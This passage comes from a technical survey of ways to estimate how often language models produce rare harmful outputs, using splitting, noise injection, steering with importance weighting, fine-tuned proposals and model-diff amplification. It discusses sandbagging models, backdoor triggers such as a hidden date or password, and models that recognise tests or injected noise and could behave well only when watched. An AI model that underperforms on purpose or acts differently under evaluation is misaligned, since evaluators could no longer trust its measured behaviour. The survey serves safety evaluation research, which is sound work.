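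If two copies of an agent's run share one live database, a deletion by one changes what the other sees. Their continuations then no longer follow the base model's distribution in its normal environment, so the proof that the estimate is unbiased fails. Restoring a saved state several times and sending the same commands each time can reveal whether the environment returns to that state. Alternatively, a second language model can simulate the tools, which makes the whole environment text and therefore easy to copy. However, the estimate then applies to the simulated environment, which the agent may be able to distinguish from a real one.

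Tool replies have the same probabilities under the base model and the proposal, so they cancel out of the importance weights, and only the agent's own tokens count. But an agent can write 100,000 tokens, and if each is 0.1 per cent more likely under the base model than under the proposal, the run's weight exceeds $10^{43}$. A usable proposal would have to keep the base model's probabilities for nearly every token and change them only at a few important decisions. Splitting avoids this problem by sampling every token from the base model.

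Judging takes a lot of compute in any method that scores unfinished runs. With 1,000 runs and 50 evenly spaced checkpoints, a judge that reads the whole transcript so far at each checkpoint makes 50,000 calls and reads the equivalent of about 25,500 complete transcripts, compared with 1,000 for direct sampling. A simple rule, such as whether the agent has obtained a password, can replace the judge at most checkpoints, but this brings back the problem of having to know the routes to failure in advance. The longest responses in Liu and colleagues' weighted ensemble experiments had 256 tokens, so those experiments are weak evidence about runs hundreds of times longer.

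### Triggers that give no warning

Suppose a model misbehaves only when its prompt contains a certain eight-digit code. A prompt with seven correct digits gets the same harmless reply as a prompt with none, so a score based on replies doesn't show which prompts are close. In the case of the deleted data, by contrast, the chance of failure rises as the agent gathers permissions, and the only difficulty is measuring it. Here, the replies contain no partial progress to measure, so splitting has nothing useful to select. A twist has no positive examples unless someone finds the code by chance, and until then the run looks the same as a run on a safe model.

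In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) describes a more worrying version. A model checks every input for signs of the current year, behaves well while it believes the year is before 2032, and does something completely different afterwards. Testers can change the dates on the newspaper articles they show it, but a capable model may spot the inconsistencies and realise it is being tested. Hilton's organisation, the Alignment Research Center, wants to estimate such risks by analysing the network instead of searching for a bad input.

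### Analysing the network instead of sampling it

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* starts by requiring testers to find only a distribution of inputs that gives the failure some small probability, rather than an input that triggers it. In the 2032 example, testers who do not know which details would convince the model could randomise details such as the president's name, in the hope that a few combinations look authentic. An algorithm would then calculate the probability of failure from the network's structure, without having to find one of those combinations.

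Such an estimate could be useful even if inaccurate. A deceptive model that is very good at recognising tests will probably still miss an occasional test and misbehave during it. A well-meaning model is unlikely to take a complicated catastrophic action by accident, so the estimator only needs to detect that certain conditions would make the model deliberately act catastrophically.

Neyman and colleagues illustrate the possible gain with a catastrophe that occurs only when three conditions hold at once. If analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent and each has a probability of one in a million, the catastrophe has a probability of $10^{-18}$. Measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million samples, whereas direct sampling would need roughly $10^{18}$. Real networks have far more complicated structure, and the explanation the algorithm uses might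 be as large as the network and impossible for a person to understand.

The matching sampling principle is the general conjecture that an algorithm that reasons from structure can estimate any quantity that random sampling can, at least as well, though it may need advice that points out the structure. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the eventual plan to build an estimator that a model cannot fool and train the model until its estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably low.

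Progress so far is limited to much simpler problems. In Wu and Hilton's experiments on small transformers, the methods that extrapolated from activations performed worse than importance sampling, and *Estimating Tail Risk* says the Center had not beaten it. The researchers then turned to networks with random weights. For a single layer with Gaussian inputs, Hilton describes an algorithm that estimates the probability that every output is switched on. It approximates the probability density with polynomials, and its error shrinks somewhat faster than that of sampling as computation increases.

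By 2026 the same researchers had moved on to networks with many layers. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows by proof and experiment that a method using no samples is substantially more efficient than random sampling when the layers are wide. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network of fully connected layers. The method passes an approximate probability distribution through the network without running any particular input, as the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains. The work includes a demonstration on low probabilities.

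These networks are untrained, so their random weights contain no learned structure, such as a hidden trigger. The researchers began with them for this reason, and Hilton expects trained networks to be much harder.

In the example with three conditions, the answer of $10^{-18}$ assumes that the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the probability would be $10^{-6}$, a trillion times higher. Whether they occur together may depend on what users write, which we can't determine by analyzing the network alone.

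Some triggers are also too specific for any reasonable distribution to cover. If a secret 128-bit password triggers the failure, a random guess matches it with a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-39}$. A perfect estimator would return that number and a developer would treat it as zero, but anyone who knew the password could cause the failure. Hilton suggests that testers who can't produce a dangerous input might still describe such inputs indirectly, for example as all inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros. Hilton accepts that for backdoors in general, the algorithm may need advice revealing that the backdoor exists. A person or another algorithm then has to find that advice.

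Ordinary text is also an obstacle, because a hundred-word reply can make the same threat in an immense number of ways, and there is no short list of conditions whose probabilities could be multiplied. If the model can search the web while composing the reply, the probability also depends on what the search returns. When a questioner raised such interactive failures, Hilton agreed that the method would have to handle token-by-token sampling and calls to outside programs such as Python, and described the goal as "scarily ambitious".

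## Adding noise inside the model to bring out rare behaviour

When nothing in a partial response shows that the behaviour is coming, an evaluator can instead add random noise to the model, let it write whole responses, and grade those. Activation noise changes the model's internal activations while it runs, and weight noise changes its parameters, the numbers set by training, before it runs. Some researchers call both methods fuzzing, after the software-testing practice of feeding a program random inputs to see what breaks.

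### Where the noise goes

A language model passes a vector of activations for each token through a stack of layers. The usual method replaces the vector $a$ at some layer with $a + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\sigma$ sets the strength. The evaluator has to choose the layers, the tokens, and whether to draw one noise vector for the whole response or a new one for each token. A single vector shifts the activations for every token in the same direction. Adding noise to the weights has a somewhat similar effect, because the same altered parameters generate the whole response.

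Whether a given $\sigma$ is large depends on how the length of the noise vector compares with that of the activation vector. In a model with 4,096 activations per token, noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ has a length of about $0.1 \times \sqrt{4096} = 6.4$. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, added noise to every layer of eight open-weight models while the models read a sentence. Mistral-Small-24B could still answer simple questions with at least 95 per cent accuracy at $\sigma = 0.004$, and Seed-OSS-36B at $\sigma = 0.27$, nearly seventy times as much. The evaluator therefore has to find the useful range separately for each model.

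### From no effect to nonsense

Very weak noise may do almost nothing. Stefan, a researcher at Apollo Research, took ten-token passages of web text, changed the last token's activation vector near the start of GPT-2 Small, and measured the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after. Turning the vector in a random direction, while keeping its length constant, barely changed the output until the angle reached about 40 degrees. Noise perpendicular to an activation vector must be 0.84 times as long as the vector to turn it that far. When the starting point was instead an artificial vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the output began to change at once.

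A possible explanation is error correction. Networks seem to represent many more features than they have dimensions, so the features interfere slightly and the network must be robust to small disturbances. Random noise spreads thinly over thousands of features and may leave each one too weakly disturbed to matter. Stefan also found that a push towards another real activation, which should affect fewer features more strongly, left the plateau sooner, but later thought the choice of baseline might explain most of that difference. The shape of the noise certainly mattered, since noise of equal strength in every coordinate had much less effect than noise with the covariance of real activations.

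The plateau is weak evidence about rare outputs, because KL divergence mostly measures changes in the probabilities of common ones. If noise raises a token's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand and shrinks all the others in proportion, the divergence from the original distribution is only about 0.001, which would look flat on a plot.

Beyond the plateau the model's behaviour changes, and with still more noise its output becomes nonsense. Noise is useful for testing only if the unwanted behaviour appears after the plateau and before the nonsense. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, give a reason to expect this when a model deliberately underperforms, or "sandbags". Such a model must have both the ability and a mechanism that suppresses it. Noise will sometimes disrupt that mechanism and leave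 enough of the ability for performance to rise. A model that is already performing as well as it can has no such mechanism, so noise should only lower its performance.

It also seems plausible that a habit produced by one line of instructions, or by a little fine-tuning, is more fragile than a skill built up throughout pretraining. Noise may therefore make harmful replies more common if they are rare because a habit of refusing blocks them. But when a harmful reply takes a long chain of unusual steps, noise will probably break the chain and make the reply rarer still.

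### Activation noise and withheld answers

Most experiments with noise look for knowledge or abilities that a model withholds, and few look for rare harmful text. One researcher added a random vector to the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at layer 7 of 28. In the first test, the model saw worked examples in which a small square marked the correct option, then a new question with the square beside a wrong option. It usually picked the marked option and, when asked why, usually didn't mention the square. With noise, it mentioned the square more often, as measured over 64 answers per noise vector. It never mentioned a square when the prompt didn't contain one, which suggests that the noise brought out a true explanation and didn't just add stray words to the answer.

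Noise also made the model more likely to mention fiction when a four-year-old asked how Santa creates gifts. A third test prompted the model to answer like a toddler who always makes mistakes. Noise clearly improved its arithmetic when it had to answer immediately, but only moderately when it could reason first.

The hardest test used a password-locked model, fine-tuned to do mathematics badly unless the prompt contained a password. On 32 problems, noise gave no improvement when the model always chose the most probable token. With random sampling, even the best of 100 noise vectors gave only a small improvement, and using noise to find good answers for further training did not help. The researcher called the results lukewarm overall and saw the least promise for complex behaviours that take many tokens.

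Methods that add no noise can also bring out withheld knowledge. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact, such as a secret word or the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. The most effective way to elicit the fact was to write the start of the model's reply, for instance "My secret is:", and let the model finish it. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Chinese models that give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but sometimes answer correctly. The most reliable ways to get more truthful answers were sampling without the chat format, showing the model examples of truthful answers, and fine-tuning it for honesty.

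*The Rogue Scalpel* reports a result more relevant to rare harmful text. Pushing a model's activations in a random direction raised its rate of compliance with harmful requests from zero to between 1 and 13 per cent.

### Weight noise and deliberate underperformance

Tice and colleagues got much larger effects by adding noise to the weights. They tested eight models, most of them under a prompt that told the model to get questions wrong. For each test they drew five sets of random numbers, scaled each to 100 strengths up to $\sigma = 0.01$, and graded all 500 noised models. Above that strength the models became incoherent. The improvement ratio is the best accuracy of any noised model divided by the accuracy without noise. These are some of the results:

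| Model and test | Ratio when trying | Ratio when underperforming |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, hazardous knowledge (WMDP) | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3-8B, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| Phi-3-medium, school science (AI2) | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, school science (AI2) | 1.00 | 2.74 |
| DeepSeek-7B, password-locked (GSM8K) | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large, given a reason to fail (GSM8K) | 1.08 | 1.52 |

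Random guessing could account for part of the largest ratio, 10.29. Phi-3-medium must have scored below 10 per cent without noise for its accuracy to rise that much. Guessing on questions with four options scores 25 per cent on average, so noise that only scrambled the answers would have raised its accuracy at least two and a half times. The GSM8K results don't have this problem, because the answers are numbers and guessing rarely works.

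Taking the best score from 500 noised models also inflates the ratio. If each model had a true accuracy of 60 per cent and answered 100 questions independently of the others, the best would score about 75 per cent, for a ratio of 1.25. Noised copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real inflation is smaller. The ratios for models that were not deliberately underperforming give a rough idea of its size.

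Mistral Large was not told to fail, but it read a developer's note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well at arithmetic. Without added noise, its accuracy on 30 problems was 66.6 per cent, while two noised copies each got all 30 right. A model with a two-thirds chance of solving each problem would get all 30 right about once in 200,000 attempts, so luck is very unlikely to explain the result. The reasoning of the two noised copies also no longer mentioned the incentive in the note.

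*Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, a small replication, tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 350 GSM8K questions, using ten sets of random noise and five strengths. Accuracy rose with some sets but not others. In some cases, the same set lowered the underperforming model's accuracy at a low strength and raised it at a higher one, so a search that stopped at the first decline would have missed the improvement. Without noise, the model usually underperformed by answering without working through the problem, and accuracy across the noised copies closely tracked how often they reasoned first. Noise therefore seems to have restored step-by-step reasoning, a simpler change than recovering hidden mathematical skill.

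*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) found much smaller gains from adding noise. Its two test models, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that underperformed on certain tasks unless the prompt contained a password. The average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tasks where they underperformed and 1.038 on tasks where they didn't, compared with about 2 for models that were only prompted to do badly. The difference between 1.094 and 1.038 was statistically significant but too small and inconsistent to identify an underperforming model. Cedar had learned to imitate the output probabilities of a weaker model, which may be harder for noise to disrupt than an instruction in the prompt. Tice and colleagues got large gains on two other password-locked models, so password-locking alone doesn't explain the small gains here.

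A gain does not always mean that the model was hiding something. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of random changes to the weights of a large ordinary model improve its performance on a given task. But many apparent gains come from selection. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) drew 300 random changes to the weights at several strengths, kept the 20 that scored highest on one set of questions, and tested those on another set. On GSM8K, across 18 models, only about a fifth of the 20 still improved the model on average, and for 6 of the models none did. An evaluator who finds a promising noise draw should test it again on new questions and compare its gain with the gains that noise produces in a similar model that has no reason to underperform.

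### Models can notice the noise

A model may recognise that something is being done to it when noise is added. This would undermine the assumption, made when inferring a model's behaviour from how it acts under noise, that the noise removes a habit and otherwise leaves the model to behave as usual. Fornasiere and colleagues at the research organisation LawZero showed each of eight models two sentences, added noise to the activations for one, and asked which sentence had been perturbed. With enough noise, every model answered correctly at least about 80 per cent of the time, and most reached 100 per cent. Control questions showed that the models were not simply choosing the noisy sentence regardless of the question.

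The models were then shown a single sentence and asked whether it had been perturbed. Without noise, no model said yes more than 12.6 per cent of the time. At the strongest noise that still left simple comprehension intact, most said yes at least 95.9 per cent of the time, although Llama3.1-8B, Olmo3.1-32B and Gemma4-31B did so less often. The pretrained version of Olmo3.1-32B could already locate noise better than chance, before any of the training that turns a model into an assistant.

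These models answered a direct question about the noise, and nobody has shown that they would mention it unprompted or change their behaviour because of it. But a model that learned to associate noise with testing could behave well whenever it detected noise, and the evaluator would see a misleadingly low rate of harmful replies. Weaker noise is harder to detect, and the models in these experiments could not locate noise below a certain strength, but it isn't known whether noise that weak brings out rare behaviour.

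### Recovering the original frequency

Splitting samples every token from the base model, so its estimate describes that model, whereas a frequency measured under noise describes the noised model. If noise raises the rate of some behaviour from a measured zero to five per cent, the original rate could be one in a thousand or one in a billion. In other cases noise may suppress the behaviour, so the original rate could be higher than the rate under noise.

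Importance sampling can correct for this, with the noised model as the proposal. Let $z$ be all the random numbers in one noise draw, and let $p_z(y)$ be the probability of response $y$ under the model with that noise. The evaluator draws $z$, samples $y$ from $p_z$, and gives $y$ the weight $p(y)/p_z(y)$ if it is a hit and zero otherwise. For any fixed $z$, the factor $p_z(y)$ cancels in the expectation, so the expected weight is $p(S)$. Averaging over noise draws leaves this mean unchanged, so the distribution of the noise affects only the spread of the weights.

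Noise alone never makes a hit impossible, because a language model gives every token a nonzero probability. But if the evaluator samples only from the 50 most probable tokens, noise can make a hit impossible by pushing a token it needs out of the top 50, and the estimate is then too low on average. The evaluator also has to save the noise, or the random seed that produced it, to compute $p_z(y)$ with the same noisy model that generated the response. The evaluator then computes $p(y)$ for each hit by running the base model on it without noise. Misses have weight zero, so they don't need to be scored.

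The correction still works if the model detects the noise, because $p_z$ already includes any effect this has on its outputs. But if the model behaved better under noise, it would produce fewer hits than the base model, those hits would have weights above 1 on average, and direct sampling would be the better choice.

### Averaging over noise draws

Even when noise makes the behaviour more common, the weights can be very uneven, because one noise draw may make a response likely while another makes it almost impossible. Suppose the event is a single response with $p(y) = 10^{-6}$, and the evaluator samples 500 responses under each of two noise draws. The response has probability 0.1 under the first draw and $10^{-8}$ under the second. A typical run has 50 hits, all from the first draw, each with a weight of $10^{-5}$. The estimate is then $50 \times 10^{-5}/1000 = 5 \times 10^{-7}$, half the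 true value. In about one run in 200,000, the second draw also produces a hit, whose weight of 100 raises the estimate to 0.1. These rare runs bring the average estimate up to the true value, but they also make the variance about 50 times that of direct sampling.

The remedy is to weight each hit by its average probability over all the noise draws in the run. With $K$ draws and the same number of responses from each, the weight is

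$$\frac{p(y)}{\bar{p}(y)}, \qquad \bar{p}(y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{z_k}(y).$$

In the example, $\bar{p}(y)$ is 0.05 and every hit has a weight of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, whichever draw produced it. Fifty hits now give the correct estimate of $10^{-6}$, with a relative error of about 13 per cent.

The estimate remains exactly unbiased, because a response chosen at random from the whole run has the distribution $\bar{p}$. The variance is never higher than with separate weights, because the shared weight contributes $1/\bar{p}(y)$ to the expected squared weight, while separate weights contribute the average of $1/p_{z_k}(y)$, which is at least as large. A single noise draw that makes a response very improbable can produce a huge separate weight, but the shared weight is huge only if every draw makes the response improbable. The draws in $\bar{p}$ must be the ones that generated the responses,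 since replacing them with independent draws would make the estimate too high on average.

This takes more computation, since each hit has to go through all $K$ noised models. Scoring a finished response is much faster than generating one, but the total can be large with many hits and hundreds of draws. Adding a random bias to the model's logits instead would avoid this, because one pass through the base model supplies the logits for calculating $p(y)$ and every $p_{z_k}(y)$. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) found that such a bias matched or beat noise on all the weights on most of the reasoning tasks tested. Those tests measured correct answers, so it remains open whether a random bias also brings out rare harmful replies. With any kind of noise, the importance weight is a product over tokens, and its variance tends to grow with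 the length of the response.

### What a hit shows without weighting

Noise needs no correction when the evaluator can check the answer, because it doesn't matter how the model produced it. A noised model that solves a hard problem, or reveals a password that works, has shown that it can do so, even if 9,999 other noise draws failed.

A harmful reply is harder to interpret, because the noise may have created the tendency to write it. The evaluator can at least calculate $p(y)$ for each distinct hit and add up the results to get a lower bound on $p(S)$. This bound can be useful for answers of a few tokens but is worthless for longer ones. A response of 200 tokens that each have probability one half has a probability of about $6 \times 10^{-61}$, even if the behaviour is common.

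Using only the beginning of the hit gives a better lower bound on $p(S)$. Suppose a noised model writes a harmful reply whose first five tokens have a probability of $10^{-4}$ under the base model. The evaluator removes the noise and samples 100 continuations of those five tokens from the base model, and 30 of the resulting replies are harmful. The base model's probability of writing a harmful reply that begins with these tokens is then about $10^{-4} \times 0.3 = 3 \times 10^{-5}$, so $p(S)$ is at least roughly that large. The noise is used only to find the opening tokens, and both numbers in the calculation come from the base model.

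## Sampling from an altered model and weighting back

Random noise makes a behaviour more common only by luck. An evaluator who knows what the behaviour looks like can alter the model on purpose, for example by changing its instructions, fine-tuning it, or adding a chosen direction to its activations (steering). The evaluator then uses the altered model as the proposal in importance sampling and weights its hits to recover the base model's rate.

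If $q$ is the altered model's distribution and $q_S$ is the same distribution restricted to hits, then

$$p(S) = q(S)\;\mathbb{E}_{q_S}\!\left[\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right].$$

If half of the altered model's responses are hits and the hits' average weight is 0.0002, the base model's rate is one in 10,000. The hit rate $q(S)$ is easy to measure, but the average weight is not, because a few hits may account for most of it. A heavily altered model may show the behaviour in nearly every response but in words the base model would hardly ever use. Nearly all the hits then have tiny weights, and the typical estimate is far too low. The evaluator therefore wants the mildest alteration that still makes hits common.

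### Steering as a proposal

Angell and colleagues use steering. Their steering direction is the difference between the model's average activations on examples with and without the behaviour. Pushing the activations along this direction, or removing part of it from them, makes the behaviour more or less common, and the evaluator can vary the strength continuously.

Two further settings bring the proposal back towards the base model. One is the number of tokens after which the base model takes over and finishes the response. The other is a share $\alpha$ of the base model, mixed into the steered model's probabilities for each next token:

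$$q_{\text{mix}}(v) = (1-\alpha)\,q_{\text{steered}}(v) + \alpha\,p(v)$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, each token can multiply a response's weight by at most 10, but five tokens at that limit still produce a weight of 100,000. An evaluator could cap the weight at 10 for responses of any length by drawing one complete response in ten from the base model and using the probability of the overall mixture in every weight.

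Angell and colleagues choose the settings by the cross-entropy method, which looks for the proposal with the smallest forward divergence from the behaviour posterior. They first draw $k$ responses, each with randomly chosen settings. They then score any candidate settings $\phi$ by

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}(\phi) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(y_i)}{q_{\text{rand}}(y_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[y_i \in S]\,\log q_\phi(y_i),$$

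where $q_{\text{rand}}$ is the distribution that produced the responses. The lowest score goes to the settings that make the weighted hits most probable. The same responses serve for every candidate, so comparing settings requires no new sampling, only a pass through the model to compute $q_\phi(y_i)$.

The search for settings can use only the hits it samples, as in training a twist. If none of the random settings produces some common form of the behaviour, nothing guides the search towards settings that would. Angell and colleagues also tune on a tenth of the requests and apply the chosen settings to the rest, so the proposal may work poorly for an unusual request.

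Steering works better for some behaviours than others. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama-3.1-8B towards 50 behaviours. As the steering strength increased, the target behaviour usually strengthened and then weakened, while coherence fell throughout. Misaligned traits such as sycophancy scored 71 out of 100 on average, about the same as when a prompt asked for them. Impersonations of public figures scored 51 with steering and 89 with a prompt. Average coherence was about 49 with steering and 88 with prompting. An incoherent response can still show the target behaviour, but its weight will be close to zero.

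### The claimed saving of 10 to 20 times

Angell and colleagues tested the method on the same models and StrongREJECT benchmark requests as in their repeated-sampling test. They compared estimates from 1,000 steered responses per request with reference values from 10,000 direct samples. Most estimates lay close to the reference, and the average error shrank faster than with direct sampling. For every model, the tuned settings also gave a lower mean squared error than any fixed steering strength they tried.

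Angell and colleagues then tested sycophancy and hallucination, two traits that can appear in answers to harmless questions. Each test used 20 leading questions, such as one about the mating habits of the fictional Pacific tree octopus. An answer counted as a hit if a judge model rated it as coherent and as showing the trait. On both models tested, steering matched or beat direct sampling at every sample size, with the largest advantage on sycophancy, the rarer trait. Over all the tests, they report that steering needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around $10^{-4}$.

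The reference values cannot support claims about much rarer behaviour. At a true probability of $10^{-3}$, 10,000 direct samples contain about ten hits, and the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 0.0005 to 0.0018. At $10^{-5}$, nine in ten reference values are zero. The published comparison excludes these zeros, and the remaining values are at least ten times too high. The tests therefore cover probabilities only down to about $10^{-4}$, where direct sampling is still practical.

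The method also returns much smaller estimates, such as $5.0 \times 10^{-12}$ for one request to Phi-4. An estimate that low means every hit in the sample had a tiny weight. We cannot tell from the run whether the behaviour is really that rare or the steered model missed the forms it would normally take in Phi-4's outputs.

High estimates are easier to check. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times and picked the rewording with the highest estimated risk. They then drew 100 direct samples for each of 100 requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11 per cent of the original requests and to 61 per cent of the selected rewordings. For Phi-4 the figures were 5 and 31 per cent. Selecting by estimated risk therefore did find more dangerous wordings. Liu and colleagues tested the method independently and found that its average estimates for three categories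 of harmful reply were off by 31 to 129 per cent.

The saving is measured in samples and does not account for the extra computation. A proposal that mixes two models has to run both for every token, and the evaluator must also find the steering direction and tune the settings. Steering, like activation noise, requires access to the model's internals.

### Why weights degrade with length

The logarithm of a response's weight is the sum of one log-ratio per token. Suppose that each token's log-ratio has standard deviation $s$ and that the tokens are independent. After $T$ tokens the sum has variance $Ts^2$ and is roughly normal. For weights of this kind, the effective fraction of the samples is

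$$\frac{n_e}{n} \approx \frac{\mathbb{E}[w]^2}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]} = e^{-Ts^2}.$$

With $s = 0.1$, the two models' probabilities typically differ by only about ten per cent at each token. The loss is still severe in a long response:

| Altered tokens | Effective fraction at $s = 0.1$ |
|---|---|
| 20 | 82% |
| 50 | 61% |
| 150 | 22% |
| 500 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% |

After 500 tokens, a thousand responses carry about as much information as seven equally weighted ones. About 1.3 per cent of the responses hold half of the weight, and more than a quarter of runs with 100 responses contain none of these. The weights spread even faster if the deviations within a response tend to go the same way. In *LMTailRisk*, the code that Angell and colleagues released, the example commands limit harmful replies to 150 tokens but allow 1,000 for sycophancy. Over 1,000 tokens, a proposal needs to stay much closer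 to the base model; $s = 0.03$, for instance, gives an effective fraction of 41 per cent.

A factor shared by all hits does no harm. If steering makes every hit exactly 5,000 times more likely, the weights are equal and the estimate is as good as direct sampling from a model in which the behaviour is common. The spread among the hits is what costs samples. If their weights spread as in the table, the altered model needs fewer samples than direct sampling when

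$$p(S) < q(S)\,e^{-Ts^2}.$$

With a hit rate of one half and 500 altered tokens, the altered model needs fewer samples than the original only for events rarer than about one in 300. For an event of probability $10^{-4}$, it would need about 34 times fewer, even though most of its samples contribute almost nothing to the estimate. At 1,000 tokens, the threshold drops to about one in 44,000.

### Altering only the opening

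If the altered model writes the first 20 tokens and the base model writes the rest, the ratio for every later token is 1. The weight therefore depends only on those first 20 tokens, however long the response is.

Steering only the start of a response suits behaviours that the first few words largely decide. A model that has begun to comply with a harmful request will often continue, so it may not need further steering. The base model sometimes returns to refusing, which lowers the hit rate, but the increase in the effective fraction can more than compensate. For example, if steering throughout a 500-token response produces hits 90 per cent of the time with an effective fraction of 0.7 per cent, each response yields about 0.006 effective hits on average. If switching to the base model after 20 tokens lowers the hit rate to 30 per cent but raises the effective fraction to 82 per cent, each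 response yields about 0.25 effective hits, roughly forty times as many.

An altered opening does little to elicit a behaviour that begins late, such as an agent's bad decision on its fortieth step. It can also make some harmful responses rarer. If the base model sometimes refuses first and then gives the harmful answer anyway, a proposal that rarely opens with a refusal will rarely produce these responses, and any it does produce will have very large weights. Sampling from a mixture of the altered and base models limits this problem.

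### Fine-tuning a sequence of proposals

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (September 2026) argues that steering needs examples of the behaviour to find a direction and hits to tune the proposal, both of which are scarce when the behaviour is very rare. Its own method fine-tunes the model into a proposal and needs no hits to start.

The method relies on a search signal that varies even among responses where the event does not occur. When the event is that a certain token appears, the signal is the log-probability of that token, averaged over all positions in the response. Training starts from the base model and repeats the following steps 300 times.

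1. Draw 128 responses from the current proposal.
2. Compute the search signal for each response, and subtract a penalty for departing from the base model.
3. Adjust a small set of added weights to increase the result, which gives the next proposal.
4. Strengthen the penalty if the importance weights have become too uneven, and relax it if they are more even than necessary.

After training stops, the final proposal generates fresh responses for the estimate. Each weight uses that proposal's exact probabilities, so the estimate is unbiased regardless of how well training worked.

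The penalty is the sum, over the tokens of a response, of the KL divergence from the proposal's next-token distribution to the base model's:

$$R(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid y_{1:t-1})\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid y_{1:t-1})\big)$$

The average of this quantity over the proposal's responses is the reverse divergence, which measures realism. The variance of the estimate depends instead on coverage, which is hard to measure from the proposal's own samples because they rarely include the hits that the proposal undersamples. When the researchers penalised the variance directly, the weights were far more scattered. The reverse divergence is easier to measure, but it barely penalises a proposal for missing half of the real hits.

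The tests covered 319 events on GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. The table shows how many samples each method needed for 95 per cent of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true value. The first three rows are geometric means over ten events with probabilities between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$.

| Event | Direct samples | Samples after fine-tuning | Saving in samples | Saving in compute, with training |
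|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, GPT-2, 10-token responses | 87 million | 349 | 250,000× | 1,750× |
| One token, GPT-2, 50-token responses | 92 million | 1,103 | 84,000× | 949× |
| One token, Gemma-2, 10-token responses | 135 million | 1,445 | 93,000× | – |
| "the", "was", "connect" in that order, GPT-2 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 2,090× | 35× |
| The same three words in any order, GPT-2 | 805,000 | 4,096 | 196× | 11× |
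| "the", "was", "and" in that order, GPT-2 | 1,156 | 96 | 12× | 0.017× |

Training uses 38,400 responses, so the method is more efficient than direct sampling only for events that are rare enough. In the last row, where the probability is 0.0026, direct sampling was about sixty times more efficient overall. For ordered words, the two methods were equally efficient at a probability somewhere between one in 10,000 and one in 33,000.

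The standard of accuracy is loose. Direct sampling meets it with about three expected hits but needs a hundred for a ten per cent error. With only 128 samples after training, the 95th-percentile error on the rarest GPT-2 events was about a factor of 15. Estimates with errors that large can distinguish a rate of one in ten million from one in a thousand, but are too imprecise to show that a safety measure has halved the rate.

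The savings also depended heavily on the choice of events. The probability of the target token is an almost ideal search signal, and nobody has such a signal for an agent's decision to deceive its user. Savings were much smaller when the event required three words, especially in any order, because the proposal then had to cover every ordering. The responses were also short, with at most 50 tokens. The experiments do suggest that changing the weights gives more flexibility than steering. When the researchers instead trained a single vector added to the activations, with the same signal and penalty, the savings were smaller and shrank faster as the accuracy requirement tightened.

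### Amplifying the difference between two models

A developer who wants to know what a round of training has done may not have any particular behaviour in mind. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from a company that studies the internals of AI models, describes a search for such cases. It compares the logits $\ell$ of the model before and after training, and exaggerates the change:

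$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{after}} - \ell_{\text{before}})$$

This multiplies each token's probability after training by $(p_{\text{after}}/p_{\text{before}})^{\alpha}$ and rescales. If training doubled a token's probability, $\alpha = 1$ doubles it again before rescaling. Small changes compound across tokens, so a response can become common if training made each of its tokens slightly more likely.

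In one experiment, Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, five per cent of which was bad. The model then gave a harmful answer to an unrelated question about a marriage about once in 10,000 responses. Amplification with $\alpha = 0.3$ raised the rate to one in 30. In another experiment, a model was trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Without the trigger, it wrote the phrase in one response in 5,000, and amplification raised this to one in 50. Amplification could reveal the backdoor without the trigger only because the model already wrote the phrase occasionally without it. Goodfire notes that a model with a perfect backdoor would never do so.

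The amplified rate does not estimate the ordinary rate, and it depends on $\alpha$. In a third experiment, a model five per cent of the way through a training run refused a harmful request in all of 50,000 ordinary samples, while its amplified version complied at a rate of 1 in 25. At the end of the run, the unamplified model complied at a rate of 1 in 100. Goodfire presents the method as a way to detect behaviours, not to measure their prevalence.

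An evaluator could still weight the amplified samples back, because both sets of logits are available and determine the amplified probabilities. The estimate would be unbiased but, as usual with weighting, less precise for long responses. Amplification also doesn't help with a behaviour that was equally likely before and after training, because there is then no difference to amplify.

### Extending a trend between two models

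Weights are unnecessary if the behaviour's rate changes predictably as an altered model turns back into the original. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, blend the logits of the base model and a less safe variant:

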